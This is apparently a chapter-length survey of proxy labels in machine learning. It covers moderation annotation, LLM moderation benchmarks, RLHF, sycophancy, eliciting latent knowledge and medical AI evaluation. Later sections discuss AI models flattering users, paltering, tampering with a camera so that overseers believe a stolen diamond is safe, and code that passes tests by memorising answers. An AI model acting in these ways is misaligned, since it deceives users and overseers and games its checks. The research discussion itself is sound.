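Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Suppose a participant is confident to degree $p$ that a skirt is short. If a wrong "yes" costs $c_F$ and a wrong "no" costs $c_M$, the participant should answer "yes" only when

$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

When participants only describe the skirt, the two mistakes seem equally bad, so the threshold is 50%. If wrongly accusing someone seems twice as bad as missing a violation, the threshold for calling it a violation rises to 67%. A participant who is 60% sure would therefore call the skirt short but not call it a violation. The experiment didn't measure how confident participants were or how bad each mistake seemed to them, so this explanation is a hypothesis, though it fits the direction of the results.

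### Effects on trained models

The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on held-out items with normative labels. In all four settings, the models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and had more false positives, predicting too many violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

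With descriptive labels, switching from the small network to a larger one improved accuracy on comments by 2.1%. Keeping the small network and switching to normative labels improved it by 5.5%. These results varied considerably between training runs, so the exact comparison is uncertain. It still matters because developers usually put far more effort into choosing a network than into wording the question for annotators.

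If benefit of the doubt fully explained the difference, a developer could keep the descriptive labels and raise the model's cutoff, because the items would stay in the same order. But the difference varied in size between settings, so the developer would need some direct judgements of violations to know how far to raise the cutoff. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend at least testing on such judgements, and suggest further training on them as a possible remedy.

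This reverses the medical case, where a human reading stood in for the disease. In content moderation, the target is the human judgement of whether a rule was violated, and the apparently more objective descriptions stand in for it. Prescriptive annotation can also fall short by this standard, because detailed guidelines may still ask annotators whether a comment meets a definition of hate speech, which Balagopalan and colleagues class as a descriptive question.

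Arguably, the descriptive labels are the correct ones. The dress code bans short skirts, so if most people agree that a skirt is short, those who let it pass are being lenient. Balagopalan and colleagues leave this open, but point out that juries usually give a verdict without first reporting findings of fact, and that many officials give reasons only if someone appeals. Direct judgements seem the better target where a wrong decision hurts somebody, since a person accused of breaking a rule normally expects the benefit of the doubt. A platform that wants its rule enforced to the letter could reasonably choose descriptive labels instead, and would then count the leniency as label error.

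### Whose judgement counts

Treating human judgement as the target is also a problem when people disagree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports an agreement score (kappa) of 0.46 among annotators of one well-known hate speech dataset, and only 0.27 among annotators of a dataset of emotions.

The usual solution is a majority vote, which makes the outcome depend on who the annotators are. Suppose 90% of annotators belong to one group and 10% to another, and 20% of the first group and 80% of the second would call a comment harassment. Only 26% of all annotators would call it harassment, so the label is "acceptable", although most of the smaller group disagrees. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that majority voting silences minorities in this way and typically defaults to a Western, white and male point of view.

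Perspectivists hold that datasets should preserve such disagreement because it is informative. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes a strong version, in which a model learns the whole distribution of answers and how it depends on who is answering. The paper criticises most existing work for reducing people to a single trait, such as race or political party, when several traits together shape their judgements. Such a model can predict that one group will find a comment threatening and another won't, but the platform must still decide whether to leave the comment up.

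*Jury Learning* (2022) makes that decision explicit. It presents software that learns how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. The developer then chooses a jury, for example one with many women and Black jurors for a model that detects online abuse, and the software predicts its verdict. In the example above, a jury of twelve with eight members from the smaller group would be expected to cast about seven votes for harassment, so the comment would be removed. When practitioners tried the system, the juries they chose changed 14% of classifications. The method offers no way to settle disagreements about who should be on the jury.

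Others think that annotators' own views should not matter at all. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that most hate speech datasets exist to train yes-or-no classifiers, which require consistent labels and therefore a specific definition of hate speech. On this view, whoever is responsible for the policy decides what it means, and if careful annotators keep disagreeing, the guidelines need more work.

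The dispute is partly about different goals. If a platform wants to know whom a comment hurts, the people it is aimed at have better evidence than bystanders, and losing their answers in an average is a measurement error. If the platform wants to enforce a published rule, annotators should set their own opinions aside as far as they can. They can do this to a considerable extent. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, two team members labelled 1,000 random posts and disagreed on 31. They settled 21 of those by discussing them and clarifying their guidelines, and a third person had to decide the other ten. A rule against "rude" content will always leave room for interpretation, so even a platform that wants only consistent enforcement has to choose whose interpretation to enforce.

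### A test on Bluesky

Majumdar and colleagues tested whether general-purpose AI models could apply a platform's policy without being trained on its decisions. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, contains 4,000 posts in four equal groups: random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged every post independently, and a third settled most of their disagreements. A post needed a label if it met one of Bluesky's published definitions. Bluesky doesn't always remove labelled posts. For example, it allows some adult content as long as it is labelled.

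The researchers judged that 34.6% of the unlabelled lookalikes should have had a label. This isn't an estimate of the share of harmful posts that Bluesky misses, because they had searched for posts similar to known violations. The result does show that the service treats similar posts differently, so its labels would make an inconsistent training set.

The table gives results for the random posts. "Policy" means the model received Bluesky's label definitions, its community guidelines and detailed rules for applying the labels. "Examples" means it received the short label definitions and a set of past decisions.

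| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's moderation service | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4, examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, so it is low whenever either of them is low. Bluesky's service flagged no acceptable posts in this sample but missed nearly all the violations. The best model found two-thirds of the violations, but almost half of the posts it flagged were acceptable. A platform that considers wrongful labels much worse than missed violations might prefer Bluesky's service despite its far lower F1. The random sample contains only about 27 violations, so each one changes recall by nearly four percentage points.

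Detailed rules helped every model. With only the one-sentence label definitions, models flagged far more posts than the researchers did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. For instance, Bluesky's short definition of "rude" covers crude language, but the detailed rules exempt swearing in exasperation at a situation or an object. A model with only the definition might flag the complaint about the late bus.

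### Why past examples worked

Surprisingly, a model that learned from examples drawn from Bluesky's past labels outperformed the service that had produced them, with an F1 of 0.59 against 0.22. The choice of examples explains much of the difference.

The service mainly errs by leaving harmful posts unlabelled. When it does label a post, it is usually right. The researchers agreed that 83.7% of the posts it had labelled needed a label, so the examples of violations were mostly sound. The examples of acceptable posts came from verified organisations, whose posts are rarely harmful, rather than from the service's decisions. This kept violations the service had overlooked from entering the prompt as examples of acceptable posts. A classifier trained on the whole log, with every unlabelled post counted as acceptable, would be trained on those violations as acceptable posts.

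The best results came from using the ten most typical posts for each label. When the examples were instead the past posts most similar to the one under review, the models flagged too many posts, particularly as rude. Alongside the examples, the models had the label definitions and what they had already learned about offensive content. The result therefore supports using a small set of well-chosen precedents, but not trusting a whole moderation log. The examples also made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower than the full policy did, and they cost more with both commercial models.

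### The researchers' reading as the standard

These scores measure agreement with the researchers, none of whom took part as an expert moderator. The rules Bluesky's human moderators follow are not public. The researchers reconstructed the detailed rules for their prompts largely from Hive's documentation, with an AI model's help. For their own labelling, they used Bluesky's published definitions and a codebook they developed in a pilot. The models' prompts contained similar definitions, which may have helped the models agree with the researchers.

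Some of the disagreement with Bluesky may therefore reflect different rules. The researchers thought that 16.3% of the posts Bluesky had labelled needed no label. Either the service was wrong about those posts, or its moderators knew a rule or context that the researchers did not. The researchers judged each post in isolation, and a reply that looks rude on its own may be a joke between friends.

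The researchers also disagreed at times about what the policy required. When two of them chose the better decision in cases where Gemma 4 and another model gave different answers, their kappa was only 0.27, compared with 0.81 on the benchmark as a whole. The scores are therefore probably a fair guide to clear violations but not to borderline ones.

### Training a model to follow any policy

A conventional classifier has one policy built into its training labels, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. A model that reads the policy along with the post can, in principle, adapt as soon as someone edits the policy. But it is hard to make the model follow the written policy instead of its general sense of what is offensive.

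Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, addressed this with training examples that contradict each other. Each example consists of a policy, a post and a label, and the same post appears under many policies. A broad hate speech policy might forbid even subtle slights against many groups, while a narrow one forbids only violent threats against a few. A post with a subtle slight is then a violation in one example and acceptable in another. A model that ignored the policy would give both the same answer and always get one wrong.

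For each of seven kinds of harm, the team wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or more lenient versions. For some harms, they also made small edits to each version, such as removing one entry from the list of protected groups. This produced 15 to 25 policies from one original.

The method works only if each policy gives a definite answer for each post. To check this, the team had an AI model reword a policy and used an AI labelling tool to label the same posts under both wordings. People reviewed the posts that received different labels and clarified the policy, repeating this until the two sets of labels, scored against each other, had an F1 above 0.9. This is an efficient way to find ambiguous wording, but if the tool misread both wordings in the same way, the labels would match and no one would review the post.

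The resulting model has 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. On policies and posts held back from training, it had an F1 of 91% for hate speech, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. The two models tied at 88% on self-harm and at 84% on an outside hate speech dataset. On harassment, the small model scored 73% and GPT-4o scored 30%. The lead researchers work for Zentropi, the company that developed the model, and they mostly tested it on policies written in the same style as its training policies.

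They also left out criteria that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true, because readers would not apply them consistently. Reddit moderators often dispute intent. The method therefore suits rules about the content of a post, but it leaves out many of the cases where a forum most needs judgement.

### Tests in which the policy changes

An ordinary test can't show whether a model follows the policy, because a model with a good general sense of what people find offensive may score well under any typical policy. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to separate this general sense from the ability to apply a given policy. It pairs 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 test cases, and all but three of the images are allowed under some policies and blocked under others. For example, a picture of a naked body might be acceptable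 on a medical education site and forbidden on a family one.

The Policy Shift Score uses pairs of cases with the same image and opposite correct answers, and a model earns credit only if it gets both right. About half of the cases should be blocked, so a model that blocked everything would have an F1 of about 67% but a Policy Shift Score of zero. Several real models come close to this pattern.

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
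|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised safety model | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% |

Song and colleagues trained the last model themselves, using matched pairs of policies for the same image. If $s$ is the model's score for "block", one part of the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; m - [\,s(\text{image, strict policy}) - s(\text{image, lenient policy})\,]\big)$$

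This is zero only if the image scores higher under the policy that blocks it than under the one that allows it, by at least a margin $m$. Since the image is the same, the model can create that difference only by using the policy. When the researchers left this part out, F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%. The trained model still did much worse on unfamiliar policies, with an F1 of 67.0% compared with 86.8% on the kinds of policy it had trained on.

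The benchmark's labels come from the procedure that Balagopalan and colleagues question. Three AI models described each image's features, and a program applied if-then rules to their majority answers. A model could therefore score well by enforcing rules more literally than people would. When people answered the same questions without seeing the labels, their answers matched the labels 88% to 90% of the time. This suggests that most of the labels are sound, but doesn't show whether the rest were too strict.

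In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that even a correct final label is "only a proxy" for applying the policy correctly, since a model can reach the right label for the wrong reason. They broke public moderation policies into 93 small rules and 92 relations between them, such as an exception that overrides a ban, and tested ten models on 2,166 combinations of image and text. The models were fairly good at noticing forbidden content, but much worse at working out how exceptions changed the outcome or recognising that they lacked the information to decide.

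In one task, models judged the same post for different audiences and purposes, such as medical education or a site for children. The best model got every version of a post right only 35.4% of the time, compared with 84.2% for human experts. The policy-following tests in *CoPE* and *PolicyShiftGuard* supply all the information needed, but a moderator often has to find out who posted something and why before applying the rules.

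### Moderation by precedent

Lu, Li and colleagues, who work with Xiaohongshu, moved the policy out of the model and into a library of 40,000 past cases. One model summarises each new post in a fixed format, keeping the phrases most likely to matter, and another converts the summary into a list of numbers. The system finds the 16 cases with the most similar numbers, discards any that aren't similar enough to the new post, and applies the most common label among the rest. If no case is similar enough, a person decides.

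When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected cases but do not change the models. After the revision that badly hurt the fine-tuned classifier, the case system's average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, and its recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. The comparison gives the case system an advantage, because it received new labels while the fine-tuned model apparently still relied on the old ones. The classifier might have recovered too, but only after someone relabelled its data and retrained it.

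Relabelling is still a lot of work. If the revision affected the same share of the library as of the whole dataset, about 8,000 cases needed a new decision. Those decisions can contain all the faults of a moderation log, and Lu, Li and colleagues warn that many near-identical cases with the same mistake can dominate a vote. But a moderator can see which precedents determined the decision on a post and correct the bad ones, whereas a mistake that a classifier has learned from thousands of labels is much harder to locate.

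### The policy and its purpose

A system that applied a platform's written policy perfectly could still fall short of what the platform wants to achieve, because the policy is only a proxy for that goal. The stated aim of Bluesky's guidelines, for example, is a safe and enjoyable experience for everyone. Moderators can't apply that aim consistently to millions of posts, so platforms write more specific rules. Meta's policy is now more than 26,000 words long.

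Chakrabarti and colleagues explain that platforms deliberately write black-and-white rules for their frontline reviewers, so that different people reach the same decision. A ban on a list of slurs, for example, is easy to apply consistently, but it misses an insult invented last week and may catch a victim describing the abuse they received. Like the contracts that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, a policy is incomplete because its writers can't foresee every case.

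Giving a model the reasons behind the rules might help it with cases the writers didn't foresee. Majumdar and colleagues found that adding Bluesky's guidelines to the short label definitions improved some models' scores. But they measured agreement with people who were applying the label definitions, so their test can't show whether a model would serve the guidelines' purpose when it conflicts with those definitions. *CoPE* is trained only to follow the policy's text. Its developers write that whether a policy's answers are wise is "immaterial" to training, and they acknowledge that a government could use such a model to censor its critics.

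To find out whether a rule serves its purpose, a platform would have to measure how the rule affects users. It could randomly assign similar communities to two versions of the rule and compare how often people receive abuse, or how many abused users stop posting. Such a trial would take much longer than running a benchmark, and the platform would first have to decide which harms to count and how much lost speech it would accept to prevent them.

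## Language models: what people would say and what is true

Gemini and Gemma, which labelled Bluesky posts in the test described above, are large language models, networks that produce text one short piece at a time. In pre-training, such a model learns to predict how existing text continues. In post-training, developers then adjust it towards answers that people, or a model of people's preferences, rate highly. If the target is a true and useful answer, the proxy in pre-training is what somebody wrote, and in post-training it is what a rater approved of.

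### Predicting human text

The usual loss in pre-training is the same negative logarithm that X-ray classifiers use, with the next piece of text as the label. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each continuation a probability equal to the share of writers who would write it. If 70% of the web pages that answer a health question repeat a myth and 30% correct it, a perfect predictor gives the myth a probability of 70%. If it always picks the most likely continuation, it repeats the myth every time. Picking the most likely continuation removes scattered mistakes, as it did with weak players' blunders in the chess models, but it doesn't remove popular misconceptions.

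In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that many people get wrong, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model they tried was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models generally did worst, probably because they were better at predicting text, including myths. These results come from before developers routinely trained models towards highly rated answers, so they are better evidence about text prediction than about today's chatbots.

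Models also learn attitudes from text. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026), a proposal for regulating AI in healthcare, notes that training text contains stigmatising attitudes towards conditions such as schizophrenia and addiction, and that several language models have given stigmatising answers about mental illness. Developers filter the text for quality, but they use language models to determine what counts as quality, which adds another proxy.

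### Predicting approval

Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers. Raters then compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. They cannot rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers fit a reward model, a second network that learns from these choices to give any answer a score $r$. In the standard version, the difference between the scores of answers $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$ predicts the choice:

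$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons between the two. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Raters may prefer a false answer, and the reward model may mispredict what raters prefer. Some developers add a step in which a language model compares the answers using written principles. Williams and colleagues point out that this model's judgements stand in for the principles, and that the reward model then imitates those judgements.

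The best-documented consequence is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Sharma and co-workers in which raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, and a 2025 study in which language models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that was so flattering it was unreliable.

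Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how often reward models favour flattery. They took questions with known answers, some of them from TruthfulQA, and added a mistaken belief, such as a wrong answer the user tentatively suggests. For each prompt they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This figure is not the rate at which chatbots flatter their users, because the model was told whether to agree and the scores came from reward models rather than people.

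A modest preference can have a large effect once a model trains on it. In the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the training. If a share $s$ of the original model's answers agree with the user's mistake, and each of these scores $g$ points more than a correction, the new share is

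$$s' = \frac{s\,e^{\beta g}}{s\,e^{\beta g} + 1 - s}$$

Suppose the model agrees 20% of the time at first. If $\beta g$ is 1, the share rises to 40%, and if $\beta g$ is 2, it rises to 65%. A model that agreed only 1% of the time at first would reach about 3% and 7% in the same two cases, so a model that is nearly certain of the right answer is harder to corrupt.

Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect by generating several answers to each prompt and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. On prompts where agreement tended to score higher, choosing from more answers made the selected one more likely to agree with the mistake. On the other prompts, it made a correction more likely. Selecting answers by reward therefore doesn't always increase flattery, and on most of these prompts it reduced it.

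They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of $g$ points brings the share back to 20%. They prove that a penalty of this form prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't test it in a full training run. The penalty also needs a detector that recognises agreement, which is hard when the user only hints at a belief. It can work well when developers know which beliefs are false, but the hard cases are the ones where developers share the user's mistake.

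Answers can also mislead without agreeing with anyone. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on three benchmarks and reports that more than 80% of the answers received the top rating afterwards, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). A developer who looked only at the ratings would have seen a large improvement.

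### Honest answers and predicted human answers

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that developers might not get an honest model even if they solved all these problems and trained only on correct labels. His argument can be put in five steps.

1. Developers want a model that reports the truth as far as it has worked it out, including on questions that people can't answer reliably.
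2. The training labels have to come from people, so developers use questions on which they are confident that the human answer $H$ equals the truth $Y^*$.
3. A model that reports what it has worked out answers these questions with $Y^*$. A model that predicts what a person would say answers them with $H$. The answers are identical, so the two models have the same loss.
4. The training score therefore gives no reason to select the honest model.
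5. On questions that people would get wrong, the honest model gives $Y^*$ and the other gives $H$.

If some labels contain predictable mistakes, the position is worse, because the model that predicts people then has the lower loss.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's locks and other devices. It predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, and others might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. To predict the video correctly in these cases, the AI must in some sense have represented the theft.

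The developers therefore add a part called the reporter, which uses the AI's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on simple scenes in which anyone can see what happened. A "direct translator", which puts what the AI has represented into human terms, would answer correctly in these scenes. So would a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the video. After a well-hidden theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

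It is unclear whether training would produce the human simulator or the direct translator. One worry is that the human simulator is simpler. An AI with a good model of the world already contains a lot of information about how people answer questions, and the simulator only has to use it. A direct translator needs rules for turning the AI's internal quantities into concepts such as "diamond" and "room", and these rules could be long and complicated. Nobody knows whether the simulator is simpler in real networks.

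### Better labels for the vault

An obvious response is to find labels that expose the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to do this and look for a case where each would fail.

A person could operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label what really happened. This would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an ideal observer who checks for every trick a human operator could think of. The AI might still find a trick that no person would understand, perhaps by exploiting an obscure fact about how transistors corrupt a computer's memory.

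Other AI systems could teach people the science they need to label such cases. But training a network to predict something may take much less computing power than explaining it in terms people can follow. At any realistic computing budget, the network could then still predict things that the people labelling its data don't understand.

Developers could instead search directly for the model of the world that makes the best predictions and have people use that. But the best model might not contain anything that corresponds to "diamond", and then people would not know how to use it to answer the question.

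### Objections to the argument

Many researchers expect a capable model to learn honest reporting anyway. According to *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a large fraction of optimists about alignment hope for a training strategy that produces this result. Even Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight, because the AI has already worked out what happened and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. Their argument shows that the training score can't guarantee honesty, not that training will produce a human simulator. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so their examples are less of a concern for someone who would accept a method that usually works.

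Christiano and colleagues' examples also assume that both the AI and the person reason with a tidy network of probabilities, which real models don't. They reply that a method that fails in a simple, possible case shouldn't be relied on in a messier one. This is a reasonable standard for a guarantee, but it gives little indication of how often the failure would happen.

Extra evidence is a stronger remedy for a classifier than for a system that acts on the world. Researchers in diagnosis check an X-ray model against a better scan, which works because the model takes no actions that could affect the scan. An engineer could install more cameras in the vault, but the AI there searches for actions that make the evidence look good, so it may find ones that fool the new cameras too.

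### Attempts at a solution

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, ran a prize for proposals. The center's *ELK prize results* describes one idea that uses pairs of situations in which the camera shows the same picture but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. Different answers would show that the reporter uses something beyond the picture, but not that its answers depend on the diamond.

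Christiano also proposed changing the training process so that it no longer favoured the simpler human simulator. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which grew out of joint work with him, found many problems with the proposal and ways to patch some of them.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent theoretical result, which is negative. It defines an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable, and a truthful answer as one that is correct. It proves two theorems about systems whose answers get the best possible training score under all the conditions in question. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every such system gives the answer the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some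 elsewhere, training may still produce a system that gives the answer the evaluator believes.

One example is a model that judges whether code is correct. An engineer labels ordinary pieces of code, and every label is right. The model could learn to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict, and either would score perfectly on these labels. The two would differ on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

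The theorems have a narrower scope than the paper's title suggests. Real models are not optimal under all conditions, and the second theorem shows only that training may go wrong. It also applies only to training that doesn't favour one capable system over another, as when the score depends only on behaviour. A method that examines the network's internal calculations could avoid this result. Friedl and colleagues hope that developers can use research on reading a model's beliefs from its internals to give feedback, but they offer no solution themselves. At the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year. The problem is now much better defined, but no training method yet guarantees an honest answer to a question people cannot check.

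### Medical models and the results of treatment

In medicine, people can often check what is true, because they can record the result of a treatment. Developers of imaging models have begun to use these results as labels. Developers of medical language models mostly have not, according to *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026), a paper on what medical AI neglects.

Kaul and Khurshid compared the training data of general-purpose medical models released since 2023. The large language models learned from web pages, exam questions, research papers and clinical guidelines, and many also learned from patients' notes and scans. As far as the two researchers know, the only such models that learned from treatments paired with their results, such as recovery or death, were much smaller ones trained entirely on health records. These smaller models process sequences of medical events instead of language.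 Trainee doctors, by contrast, spend years watching what happens to the patients they treat.

Kaul and Khurshid show what can go wrong when answers are checked against a text instead of the actual result. Some developers write test questions from a drug's official label and have a language model check the answers against that label. Kaul and Khurshid used the published case of a woman whose repeated pancreatitis cleared up after her doctors gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. The label doesn't cover this use, and Google's Gemini accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer. When they attached the case report, Gemini correctly answered that the drug was effective with low certainty. It also correctly rejected the drug for an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol. One case is weak evidence about a drug, but Gemini's answers show that the fault lay in the label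 and not in the model's reasoning.

Clinicians' opinions have a similar role in HealthBench, a benchmark in which the language model GPT-4.1 grades other models' answers. Its developers concluded that GPT-4.1 agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other. Kaul and Khurshid looked at the 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. The two clinicians disagreed with each other in about a quarter of these cases, and all three judges agreed in 66%.

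If the three were right whenever they all agreed, and GPT-4.1 was wrong in every other case, GPT-4.1 would be 66% accurate and the clinicians about 88%. If GPT-4.1 was instead right every time, the clinicians would be 79% accurate. The agreement scores are the same either way, so they can't show whether GPT-4.1 is much worse or much better than the clinicians.

Evaluations of treatment advice seldom use real outcomes either. Kaul and Khurshid examined 789 published evaluations of language models that nominally involved treatment and found that 89% relied on guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 were reusable benchmarks that focused on treatment and used real outcomes.

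Kaul and Khurshid recommend training more on long-term patient records and testing more against randomised trials, and they answer several objections. Records raise privacy concerns, but developers already train on sensitive notes and scans, and methods exist for learning about groups without exposing individuals. They concede that text is more plentiful and easier to process, and that the change may take years. Trials can be too small or lose participants, and they often exclude typical patients. Kaul and Khurshid reply that these flaws are known features of a trial's design, so researchers can try to allow for them.

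Others hold that any medical AI must in practice agree with guidelines and expert consensus. Kaul and Khurshid answer that the evidence behind medical practice is often uncertain or disputed, and that AI should help resolve these uncertainties and disputes instead of repeating them. They also deny that focusing on treatment would devalue work on diagnosis, since understanding treatment helps a model identify which diagnostic details matter.

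Testing models against trials is easier to justify than training them on records. A model trained on recorded outcomes could make the same kind of mistake that Caruana's program made about asthma, whereas trials assign treatment at random. If developers can correct for doctors' choices, records are still worth using because they cover far more patients and treatments than trials do.

### Four training methods in infertility care

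*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows how two human proxies can give conflicting assessments of the same model. The study used 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. From a patient's age, hormone levels, scans and history, a model had to name the type of infertility, give an initial diagnosis, and choose the treatment, the drug protocol for stimulating the ovaries, and the starting dose. The decisions of the patient's doctor served as the "ground truth".

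The researchers started from an open medical model with 8 billion parameters and compared four methods.

- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the doctors' decisions, along with an explanation of each. Another AI model had written the explanations, guided by six examples that experts had prepared.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the fine-tuned model to prefer the reference answer to its own earlier answer.
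- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) had the fine-tuned model produce several answers to each case, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The score depended on how well four of the five decisions matched the doctor's. It ignored the explanation and the initial diagnosis.
- In-context learning left the fine-tuned model unchanged and added written clinical guidance to the prompt.

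GRPO had the best automatic scores overall. DPO did badly on the initial diagnosis, matching it completely in only 4.6% of cases. Specialists then rated the fine-tuned model and the GRPO model on 100 cases, without knowing which model had produced which answer. They also chose the best answer to each case from the two models' answers and the original doctor's.

| Measure | Fine-tuned model | GRPO model |
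|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with the doctor on three decisions | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| Agreement on the choice of treatment | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| Agreement on the drug protocol | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| Specialists' rating of the reasoning, out of 5 | 4.17 | 4.08 |
| Specialists' rating of the plan's feasibility, out of 5 | 4.21 | 4.09 |
| Answers with invented or irrelevant content | 18.6% | 15.0% |
| Specialists' choice as best answer | 51.2% | 26.2% |

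The specialists chose the original doctor's answer only 22.7% of the time. Liu and colleagues think that GRPO harmed the explanations because it rewarded only the decisions, whereas fine-tuning had taught the model to explain its reasoning as an expert would. The differences in the ratings were small and only just statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the specialists clearly preferred the fine-tuned model's answers.

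Liu and colleagues call this an "alignment paradox", but it is less puzzling given that the two scores measure different things. The automatic score measures agreement with one doctor's decision, so it counts a different but equally reasonable drug protocol as an error. The specialists' ratings measure approval, which may depend partly on how well an answer reads. No one measured how many patients became pregnant or had complications, so the results can't show which model would treat patients better. They also can't show whether either model would do better than the original doctors, even though the specialists preferred both models' answers to the doctors'.

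### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and software, a program rather than a person can assign the score. Lean, a proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. A software test runs code and compares the result with the required one. Shapira and colleagues note that if such a score favours wrong answers, the cause is a badly specified check rather than raters' tastes.

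Liu and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1, a model released in 2025, was trained with GRPO and did far better on mathematics questions than the model it started from. In their own study, the same algorithm raised average agreement by less than half a percentage point. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and one important difference is that the answer to a mathematics question doesn't depend on what a particular doctor decided.

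An independent check also doesn't penalise answers that are better than a human label. Lean accepts a valid proof whether or not anyone has thought of it before. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades, often in a form that Lean could check, and they regularly completed programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The systems had learned a great deal from human text, but the open problems had no human solution to imitate.

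A check still covers only what somebody wrote into it. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. If the statement accidentally assumes a number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3, anything follows from it, and Lean will accept a worthless proof. A person therefore has to compare the statement with the original question. Lean also does not check whether a theorem is interesting or whether anyone can learn from the proof.

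Software tests leave out more, because they usually try only a few of the possible inputs. If a developer tests a sorting program on three lists, a program that has stored the three sorted lists will pass. Hidden tests on new lists would catch this, but they wouldn't reveal that the program is insecure or that the customer needed something else. Developers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification for every input, but the specification itself may still be wrong or incomplete.

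Medicine has no check as fast or as cheap. A randomised trial comes closest, but it can take years, and it compares groups of patients instead of marking each answer right or wrong. As a compromise, Kaul and Khurshid suggest testing whether models can predict the results of completed trials. Developers would have to keep those results out of the training text, since a model trained on the published paper could repeat its findings without understanding the treatment.
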